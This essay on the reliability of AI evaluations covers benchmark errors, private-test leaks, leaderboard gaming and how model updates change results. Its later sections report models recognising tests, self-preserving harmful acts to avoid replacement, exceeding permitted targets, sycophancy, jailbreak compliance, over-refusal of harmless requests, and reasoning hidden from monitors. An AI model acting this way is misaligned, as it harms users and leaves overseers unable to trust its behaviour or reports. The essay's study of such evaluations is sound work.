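OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement, and then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers reviewed separately. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

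These figures also make the 80.3% hard to interpret. The best model failed only about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents judged broken. The agents judged only about 30 of the 200 broken because their tests let incomplete solutions through. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model must have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out or got wrong. The Decoder reports one case in which the description asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two.

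OpenAI retracted its recommendation on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it. *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a post by the software vendor Hyrax, points out that companies had been using these scores to choose products. This time OpenAI named no specific replacement and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

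Both audits caught errors that a saturation index would miss, but they were expensive. OpenAI also has a stake in the results because it competes on these benchmarks, though publishing the flawed tasks lets others check its reasoning. Other organizations don't have to follow its decision. Epoch AI keeps a page for SWE-bench Verified labeled "Flawed", and its own runs use the 484 tasks it could validate on its machines. The page keeps the old results available for comparison, and the label warns readers not to take a high score at face value.

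## How private tests have worked in practice

If the developer hands over the model, the evaluator can keep a private test's questions on its own computers. But most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy.

### Tests on the evaluator's own machines

NIST has tested face-recognition software on hidden photographs for about two decades. Vendors submit algorithms to its Face Recognition Vendor Test, and NIST runs them all on the same data. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST often keeps the photographs secret even after a round of testing ends, but publishes detailed error rates, such as how often an algorithm mistakes two people for the same person. NIST is a government institute with no product of its own to sell, which helps people trust results they can't reproduce. Truong and colleagues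 mention no leaks, although an outsider who can't see the photographs would struggle to detect one.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a similar programme for a wider range of models, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The first three tasks all involve analysing images, and they come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. An overview by NIST (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a useful task to perform on it.
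2. Developers submit models, which NIST tests in order of arrival, as capacity allows.
3. NIST runs the models in a closed environment and scores them all with the same metrics.
4. A public leaderboard shows each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty.

NIST's AITE programme started with results from a single model, so models cannot be compared yet. In its first phase, it will accept only a very limited number of new tests and models. The programme's overview gives no cap on how often one developer can submit. Without one, repeated submissions could lead to adaptive overfitting once the programme grows. The programme's website, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

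NIST promises to protect both models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material. A company may still hesitate to hand over a model that was very expensive to train. Face-recognition vendors have long agreed to hand over theirs, but it is too early to know whether the leading AI developers will.

### Sending the questions to the developer

A single run can expose an entire test if the developer receives the questions, because its staff or a stronger model could work out the answers without the answer key. Tests of coding agents expose even more, because the developer's servers also receive the files the agent opens and the output of the programs it runs.

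Private test questions can leak by accident. If a company trains on its users' conversations and forgets to exclude the evaluator's account, the questions can end up in the training data.

ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, has different tiers of secrecy. Its second version, from 2025, has a large set of practice puzzles and three test sets of 120 puzzles each. One test set is public. A nonprofit holds the other two and publishes the scores. The semi-private set is for commercial models, which receive the puzzles over the internet, so the organisers accept some risk of a leak. The third and most secret set is for a contest on Kaggle, where entrants upload their programs and Kaggle runs them without an internet connection. Developers of the strongest models won't upload them, so those models can't be tested on the third set.

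Even the strictest tier reveals some information about its puzzles through the scores. The first version had only 100 fully private puzzles, and contestants received more than 10,000 scores on them over four contests. Even for models fixed in advance, a margin of error wide enough to cover 10,000 scores on 100 questions would be about 25 points. The real inflation was probably much smaller, because the majority-vote attack would not work on these puzzles. Each answer is a whole grid of colours, which random guesses almost never match.

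### Protecting questions on someone else's servers

The simplest protection is an agreement that the developer won't log the questions or train on them. The evaluator then has to trust both the developer's intentions and its record-keeping, since a promise from the legal department doesn't ensure that every engineering team excludes the right data. Holding back a few questions, as with GSM1k, can help reveal a breach, but only after the test has been spoiled.

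Secure computation could reduce the need for trust. One form uses a secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a processor. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and neither can read the other's material. The chip issues a signed record of which program it ran. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to check that the program doesn't copy the questions out. Cryptographic methods can go further and let a model work on encrypted questions, but they are still far too slow for a large language model.

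The evaluator can also retire each question after one use. Then it doesn't matter much if the developer keeps a copy, but the evaluator has to pay for new questions every time, and readers have to trust that the new ones are as hard as the old. The evaluator can compare the difficulty of the two sets by running an older model on both, but if that model is commercial, its developer will receive the new questions. The evaluator should therefore run it last or use an open model.

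Truong and colleagues recommend a mixture of renewing questions and limiting how often any model sees them. None of these measures prevents benchmark-targeted training.

### When the owner has other interests

Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, runs a group of leaderboards called SEAL. Domain experts write the questions, and Scale publishes the scores but keeps the questions secret. To limit leaks, Scale may exclude a model that could have seen the questions in an earlier test.

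The main worry is that Scale also supplies training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) counts SEAL among private evaluators, meaning organisations that hide some or all of the evaluation process. Citing that paper, Truong and colleagues point out that a company that supplies both training data and tests may build similar patterns into both, which would give a client's model an advantage even if no question leaked. Meta, whose models Scale ranks, also bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Truong and colleagues don't claim that Scale has deliberately favoured anyone, but outsiders can't check whether it has.

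FrontierMath shows why it can matter who owns a private test. Epoch AI released this benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them private. The next month, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, up from less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the benchmark, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

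When Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing time and on a different selection of problems, so the gap does not prove cheating. Models have since become far better at mathematics, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the episode shows that a developer can have access to a test that ranks its models, even when the test is hidden from the public.

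As a remedy, Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. If an OpenAI model does worse on these than on the other 250 or so, it may have been trained on the solutions OpenAI had. But with so few problems withheld, the comparison can reveal only a large advantage. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on the two groups has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

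### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Users of Chatbot Arena type their own prompts, get replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so there is no fixed set of questions. They are not paid. University researchers started Chatbot Arena in 2023, and it later became a company, LMArena.

The Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system in chess. Ignoring ties, the probability that model A beats model B is

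P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a and b are the two models' scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning just under 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had tested many versions of a model under code names, and that the public saw a score only for the version the developer chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 in the same period. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

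A developer's gain from private trials depends on why the versions' scores differ. Suppose 50 versions are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score will be too high by an average of 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points for the same numbers of versions and votes.

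Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The results depend heavily on how much the simulated versions vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and the discrepancy between the two reported gains strengthens this objection.

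If the versions really differ in quality, a developer that picks the best one gets a better model, at least as judged by Arena users. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. But a developer that submits only one version doesn't get the same help, so a model's rank can then depend on the number of versions its developer tried as well as the developer's ability to build models.

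Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the scores are consistent because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but it also makes selective publication a problem, because a developer that could keep the higher score would gain four places from a 17-point difference that can easily be luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

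LMArena's strongest argument is that votes keep coming in after release, and luck doesn't carry over to new votes. If a score starts out 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will cut the error to about 7 points on average. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the error. The company said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every version's score and to limit each developer to, say, three private versions at a time.

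LMArena also denied giving anyone special treatment. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit versions if there was capacity. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. In its first reply, it stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main point, which was that developers could choose which version to release after seeing the scores.

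### Training on the Arena's prompts

Private trials also give developers data. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt users send to it, so entering more versions in the Arena brings it more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, while the startup Reka's maximum was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It also disputes some of the figures for open models, which it says made up 40.9% of the leaderboard.

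These prompts are useful partly because one month's prompts are a good guide to the topics and style of the next month's. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of Arena data and other examples, keeping the total amount of training the same. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of a small Llama 3.1 model.

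| Share of Arena data in the extra training | Wins on ArenaHard (%) | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The share of wins more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. MMLU is a poor check for that, though, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without learning more facts for an exam. A different set of realistic prompts, with human judges, would have been a better check. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't directly measure a gain on the Arena. It does show that practising a test's kind of question can raise a model's score even when the questions change every day.

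The mix of prompts has also changed, with English falling from more than 80% in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. A model that left the Arena in 2023 was scored mostly on English prompts, but it is now listed beside models that faced a much wider mix of languages. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the Arena listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the others.

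### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose that benchmarks hide their content and make their design public, but none of the AI benchmarks they examine fully matches this proposal. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, so its questions can leak. NIST's face tests come closer, but outsiders know little about the specific tasks. SEAL hides its questions well but discloses mostly broad categories.

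The SAT is a model for private tests. The College Board, which owns it, publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades, so a university can judge whether the exam is useful without seeing upcoming questions.

The comparison between College Board exams and private AI tests fails in several ways. Students can't remember and pass on a whole exam, but an AI developer may receive every question on its own servers. Students practise from the published specifications, while a developer can generate thousands of imitation questions and train on all of them. The College Board's studies of college grades would also be hard to copy, because they follow students for up to four years, and most AI models would be out of use by then.

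It is also unclear whether owners should publish the scoring rule. Truong and colleagues count it as content, which they say owners should hide, but they also list scoring criteria among the things owners should publish. They argue that Chatbot Arena's public formula encourages developers to optimise for it. Hiding the formula would not have stopped developers from submitting many versions and releasing the best, and it would have prevented Singh and colleagues from calculating how much developers gained by doing so.

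### What outsiders cannot check

Some researchers think that test owners should publish everything and deal with leaks by adding new questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge the main arguments for this view: hidden material conceals bias, prevents others from reproducing results and favours people with special access.

OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they were public. If the tasks had been secret, only their owner could have found the errors, and it would have had little reason to announce them. Private benchmarks also saturate, and an outsider who can't read the questions can't tell whether the remaining failures come from the models or from broken questions.

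An owner can allow some checking without publishing the whole test. If 6% or more of the questions were faulty, an independent expert who read 50 chosen at random would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. The expert could also check whether the questions match the published design. A sample is much less useful for detecting favouritism, because a model can gain an unfair advantage from questions that are individually sound. To detect favouritism, outsiders need to know who paid for the test, who has seen it and what else its owner sells. An owner can disclose all of this without revealing any questions, and Epoch AI's failure to do so caused much of the damage to FrontierMath's reputation.

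Publishing expired questions is another option, but the errors then come to light only after people have used the scores.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator with a private test usually sees only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late, because some serious incidents happen during development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in the outcome because it has been preparing to do such work.

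Anthropic and OpenAI both promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company followed its commitment by giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The access had begun by mid-October, and METR would publish its results. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) expressed OpenAI's support for laws requiring independent assessment. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

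The companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". This would have been a considerable change from June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises their replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with decided for themselves what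 to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted to remove secrets, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

Anthropic let METR disagree with it publicly in METR's first results under the company's new terms, which came out on November 5. In one report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

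However, readers can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on the missing evidence, so readers learn more than they would from a report with undisclosed cuts.

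OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz considers the organisations good choices but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge, since OpenAI offers only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

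Who pays the evaluators is also a problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic itself has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that changing who pays isn't enough. Even when evaluators work without payment, a developer that invites them can still set the terms and restrict what they report. Some US states have begun to set up official approval for evaluators, which could make them less dependent on developers' invitations.

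Embedded evaluators could help detect test questions that have leaked into training data, a problem that private tests leave unsolved. OpenAI has agreed to show its evaluators some training data, which they could search for a benchmark's questions or close imitations. This would be much more direct than inferring a leak from a drop in scores. But Anthropic counts training information among the things it can't share publicly, so an evaluator who found a leak might be able to publish the conclusion but not the evidence.

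## What changes in a model do to its evaluation results

Even a perfectly secret test measures only one version of a model in one set-up. Developers release new versions, and the software around a model changes too. Depending on what changed, an old result may still be accurate to within a few questions in 2,000, or it may be completely out of date.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released three months apart. The researchers asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

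But all 500 numbers were prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tried 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that shortcuts such as checking the last digit wouldn't work. The March version called almost all of these prime too, and the June version called almost everything composite. Neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime. The March version would typically list the possible divisors and then declare, without dividing, that none worked.

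Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability q, whatever the number is. It scores q on primes and 1 − q on composites, so it averages 50% on an even mix. If q drops from 0.976 to 0.024, its score on a test made only of primes falls by 95 points, while its score on an even mix stays at 50%. So the study measured a change in the default answer of GPT-4, which had little ability to tell primes from composites in the first place.

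Chen and colleagues also gave the models 50 programming problems and sent their answers to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% to 10%. One likely reason is that the June version put extra quotation marks around its code, so the judge couldn't run it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. But Chen and colleagues had asked for the code only, and in a later paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time*, they named a decline in following instructions as a common factor behind many of the changes. Such a decline hurts a company whose software runs the model's answers automatically, even if the model can program as well as before.

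Narayanan and Kapoor expected updates to change a model's behaviour but leave its capabilities much the same, because developers update a model through post-training, which is cheaper than repeating pretraining. This was reasonable in 2023, but capability gains now come increasingly from post-training, so an update can easily change both.

Rerunning the 500 primes on every new version of GPT-4 would have measured the change precisely but led to the wrong explanation for it. Adding composite numbers revalidated the test.

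### Lower precision and larger batches

Some changes involve no training. A provider can store a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, or process many users' questions in one batch, which slightly changes how the computer rounds its sums.

*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how batch size and numerical precision affect three open models' accuracy on two tests of social bias. It used about 2,000 text questions from BBQ and about 2,000 questions about images from BBQ-V. The baseline ran each model with 16-bit numbers, one question at a time. Larger batches changed accuracy by at most 0.35 percentage points, a net change of about seven questions. Switching to 8-bit numbers changed it by at most 0.75 points. With 4-bit numbers, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 7.1 points in five of the six combinations of model and test,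 and rose by 1.1 points in the sixth.

The table gives the change in accuracy on BBQ, in percentage points. Half of the questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't give enough information to choose between the people it mentions. The other half are clear.

| Model | Larger batches | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit, ambiguous half | 4-bit, clear half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.20 | −0.15 | −4.45 | −9.10 | +0.20 |
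| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −0.05 | +0.10 | −4.20 | −7.20 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −0.20 | +0.15 | −7.05 | +0.30 | −14.40 |

The 4-bit Qwen models more often gave a wrong answer when the text didn't contain enough information to decide. Gemma did worse when the text did contain the answer, perhaps because it had become too quick to say it couldn't tell. Another language model rated the bias in Gemma's reasoning, and that rating improved from 2.84 to 2.24 (lower is better). A company that tracked only bias would have concluded that compression had improved the model, even though it now gave many more wrong answers to questions that the text settled.

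El Kady and colleagues also tried smaller tests as a way to make repeated evaluation cheaper. Using half the questions changed average accuracy by −0.3 to +1.3 points. With about an eighth of the questions, the result depended much more on which ones they kept. For Qwen3 on the image questions, the standard deviation across five selections rose from 0.8 to 2.9 points. The selections overlapped, so independent ones would probably have varied more.

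Running half of the questions in larger batches used between 11% and 58% of the original energy, and accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the full result. That is good enough for frequent checks for serious problems, but El Kady and colleagues recommend the full benchmark for final claims.

### Updated weights

New training can change many individual answers while barely changing the average. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 467 visual puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. Both models improved by about two points between March and June, but the June version of GPT-4 failed some puzzles that the March version had solved.

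Reynolds recommends reporting two numbers for this reason. If δᵢ is the change in the score on question i, out of N questions, then

net change = (1/N) Σ δᵢ

instability = (1/N) Σ |δᵢ|

If half of the questions improve by 0.2 and half get worse by 0.2, the net change is 0 and the instability is 0.2. Neither number measures failures that stay the same. If a model gives the same ten dangerous answers before and after an update, both numbers are 0 for those answers, so the evaluator also needs to report the failures.

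Refusal rates changed more than puzzle scores. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the researchers put the same questions inside a popular "jailbreak", a prompt that tries to get around a model's refusals, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5's results moved in opposite directions, rising from 2% to 8% on the plain questions and falling from 100% to 96% with the jailbreak. With so few questions, the GPT-3.5 changes could be due to chance, but there is no reason to assume that a retest on plain questions also shows how a model responds to jailbreaks.

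### New prompts, filters and tools

Users usually reach a model through a product, which adds standing instructions (the "system prompt"), tools such as web search, and filters against misuse. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, compares the model Muse Spark with Meta AI, the assistant built on it. The model alone wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests. Meta AI refused 30.3% of them in its default mode and 17.6% in its slower Thinking mode.

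No fixed correction would convert between the bare model's results and the assistant's. On OR-Bench, another test of harmless requests, the default assistant refused less often than the bare model (5.1% against 8.0%). Meta also warns that its results for the assistant hold only around the time of launch, because it may update the surrounding system often.

Safeguards can change which model an evaluator is testing. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged prompts in place of Claude Fable 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal instead. They could count the refusal as a failure, which would understate Fable 5's ability, or let Opus 4.8 try the question, which would mix two models in one score.

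### Longer reasoning and findings of inability

More computing time can raise a score considerably. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark at 39.9% in Thinking mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta reported 58% in "contemplating" mode, which runs several reasoning agents in parallel. BestHub's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark* gives 50% for the same mode without tools, so tools account for about eight points of the gain. Differences between the two testers' methods may explain part of the rest.

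Better elicitation of this kind can overturn a finding that a model can't do something, even though nobody has retrained the model. Failure in one set-up doesn't rule out success in another, whereas one success in any realistic set-up is enough to show that the model has the ability, so later failures don't overturn that finding. Muse Spark scored 39.9%, for example, but could answer at least half of the exam with more time and better tools.

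A refusal can also look like inability. Meta therefore keeps a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, without the training that teaches the model to refuse, and uses it to estimate an upper limit on dangerous abilities. It also adjusts prompts and tools for each kind of test. Both steps make a finding of inability more credible, but the finding holds only for the elicitation methods available at the time.

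Longer reasoning also affects behaviour. In Meta's test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Muse Spark's rate fell from 62.9% to 57.7% when it reasoned for longer.

Models that reason at length may also have changed how scores on different benchmarks relate to one another. Reynolds cites an analysis by Krakauer (2026) of four benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores in 2023 and 2024. This fell to 64% after these models arrived. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, and it covers only four benchmarks. If the result holds up, a high score on one test has become a weaker reason to expect high scores on others, and anyone using one benchmark to stand in for several would need to check again whether it can.

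### New architectures

A test of outputs needs only the model's answers or actions, so an evaluator can run the same coding test on a new model with a completely different internal design, and the score will mean much the same thing. The evaluator does have to run the test again, because the old model's result doesn't transfer to the new one.

Other evaluations depend on how the model computes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read this text for signs of deception or other unwanted plans. This works only to the extent that the text includes the important steps. A recurrent model can feed its internal results back through the network instead of writing them down, so more of its reasoning may be missing from the text. If an evaluator finds fewer signs of unwanted plans in a recurrent model's text than in its predecessor's, the model may be behaving better,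 or it may no longer be writing down the suspicious reasoning.

The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to follow than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research warned that scaling up recurrence could destroy evaluators' ability to monitor models through their written reasoning. Monitoring that looked only at actions worked better on Astra than on Sol, as we would expect if architecture matters more for tests that read reasoning than for tests that look at outputs.

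Tests that use a model's internal activity are even more fragile. An evaluator might train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise deception from the activity in one layer of a network. A model with a new architecture may have no corresponding layer, and even an update that keeps the architecture can shift the pattern the probe learned. The evaluator then has to build a new probe and show that it works, which requires new examples of deception.

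### New users and inputs

Results can also change when only the inputs change. Reynolds examines data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions without changing the answers. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was 0.7 points, but the median instability was 6.8 points. Many questions became easier or harder for the models, and these changes nearly cancelled out. They might not cancel out for a user whose questions all resemble the ones that became harder.

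New users can introduce risks that the first evaluation deliberately left out. Meta released Muse Spark only inside its own products, without an API, and assessed the biological and chemical risks most relevant to that release. It postponed a full assessment of whether well-funded experts could use the model to develop new kinds of biological weapons. A later release could require that assessment even if Meta had not retrained the model.

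Some poor results were also less urgent because of how people would use the model. Muse Spark committed harmful acts in 47.7% of cases in a simulated company where such acts were the only way for an AI agent to protect its goals or avoid replacement. Meta notes that the assistant doesn't work as an autonomous agent of this kind. If Meta gave it control of people's email, the old result would matter much more.

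### Models that recognise the test

Newer models can also make an evaluation less valid by recognising it, especially if it tests behaviour.

Meta used a language model to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for suspicion that it was in a test, and found it many times more often on public benchmarks than on internal ones. The summary of Meta's report gives rates of 19.8% on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones, while the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The 17.6% is a simple average over six public tests of very different sizes, and two versions of a deception test, with rates of nearly 36% each, raise it. Pooling all the responses in Meta's table gives about 10% for the public tests and 1.2% for the internal ones.

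This could be an argument for private tests, because Muse Spark may have learned about the public ones from discussions in its training data, but Meta suggests that its internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic. The two groups also test different things. Two of the three internal tests are about what a user really wants and look like ordinary conversations, while the deception test puts the model under pressure to lie. Private and public versions of the same scenarios would make a fairer comparison.

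Meta then compared responses with and without signs of awareness, and found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations. One of them, AbstentionBench, tests whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information. Muse Spark correctly declined in 82% of the responses that showed awareness and 57% of the others. Only 8.5% of responses showed awareness, so even if awareness caused the entire gap, it raised the overall score by only about two points. Awareness may not explain the whole gap, because the questions that look most like tests may also be the easiest to get right.

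This analysis would miss any awareness of being tested that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Anthropic found much more written awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and Sonnet 5's internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far. OpenAI studies a broader category, which it calls metagaming, where a model reasons about oversight or feedback outside the task itself. It warns that models may not keep expressing such reasoning legibly. A drop in written remarks about tests could therefore mean that awareness has become harder to detect.

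The count can also rise because a model refuses more often or phrases its refusals in new ways. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such remarks than for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to these two causes, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

Sometimes a model's awareness of being tested makes an evaluation useless. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios that tempted models to blackmail, murder or frame people, although it had published results from the same suite for earlier models. Anthropic could still run and score the suite, but its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that it no longer trusted the suite to represent behaviour in real situations because Haiku 4.5 had often recognised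 the scenarios as tests.

A perfect result is harder to interpret. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be much more trustworthy than Sol, or better at recognising this kind of test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

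### Which results an update reopens

Repeating every evaluation after every release would be very expensive. Reynolds argues that it is unnecessary, because the only steps in an argument that need to be checked again are those whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changes. In an invented example, a law firm uses an AI application to draft research memos, which lawyers then review. If the model changes, the firm needs new evidence about the memos, but it can usually keep its definition of a suitable request, its reference answers and its scoring rules.

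Muse Spark's contemplating mode is a real update on which to try this. Meta published a separate safety assessment of it, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), in June. Applied to the claims that Meta had made in April, Reynolds's rule gives roughly these results:

- Meta can keep its threat scenarios, test questions and scoring rules, since none of them depends on how long the model reasons.
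- It can also keep the finding that the model is high-risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards. Extra reasoning is unlikely to remove an ability.
- Findings of inability reopen. Meta had rated the cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower largely because Muse Spark's hacking skills fell well short of what the threat scenarios required, and more reasoning could narrow that gap.
- Findings about refusals reopen in part. A filter that checks the user's request works the same way however long the model reasons afterwards, but the model's own refusals may change.
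- Findings about behaviour reopen, since extra reasoning had already shifted the sycophancy score by five points.

Meta retested refusals, found them still strong for dangerous work in chemistry and biology, and kept the same safeguards. So the rule gives sensible answers in this case. It saves more of the work of designing tests than of running them, because a change to how the model reasons affects most of the measured results.

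The rule is hardest to apply when an update has effects that nobody expects. In the law firm's case, a new model could make the lawyers' review less effective even though the lawyers and their instructions stay the same. Reynolds points out that reviewers may trust fluent errors more readily. If the new model makes more of those, the lawyers will catch a smaller share, and the old evidence about their review no longer applies. Similarly, it would have been hard to guess that 4-bit numbers would hurt Gemma on clear questions and the Qwen models on ambiguous ones. Testing a small sample from the supposedly unaffected steps would help catch such effects with little extra work.

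When a provider won't disclose what changed or let customers keep an old version, Reynolds recommends authorising the system for fewer uses, or only under certain conditions.

### How many trials a finding of absence needs

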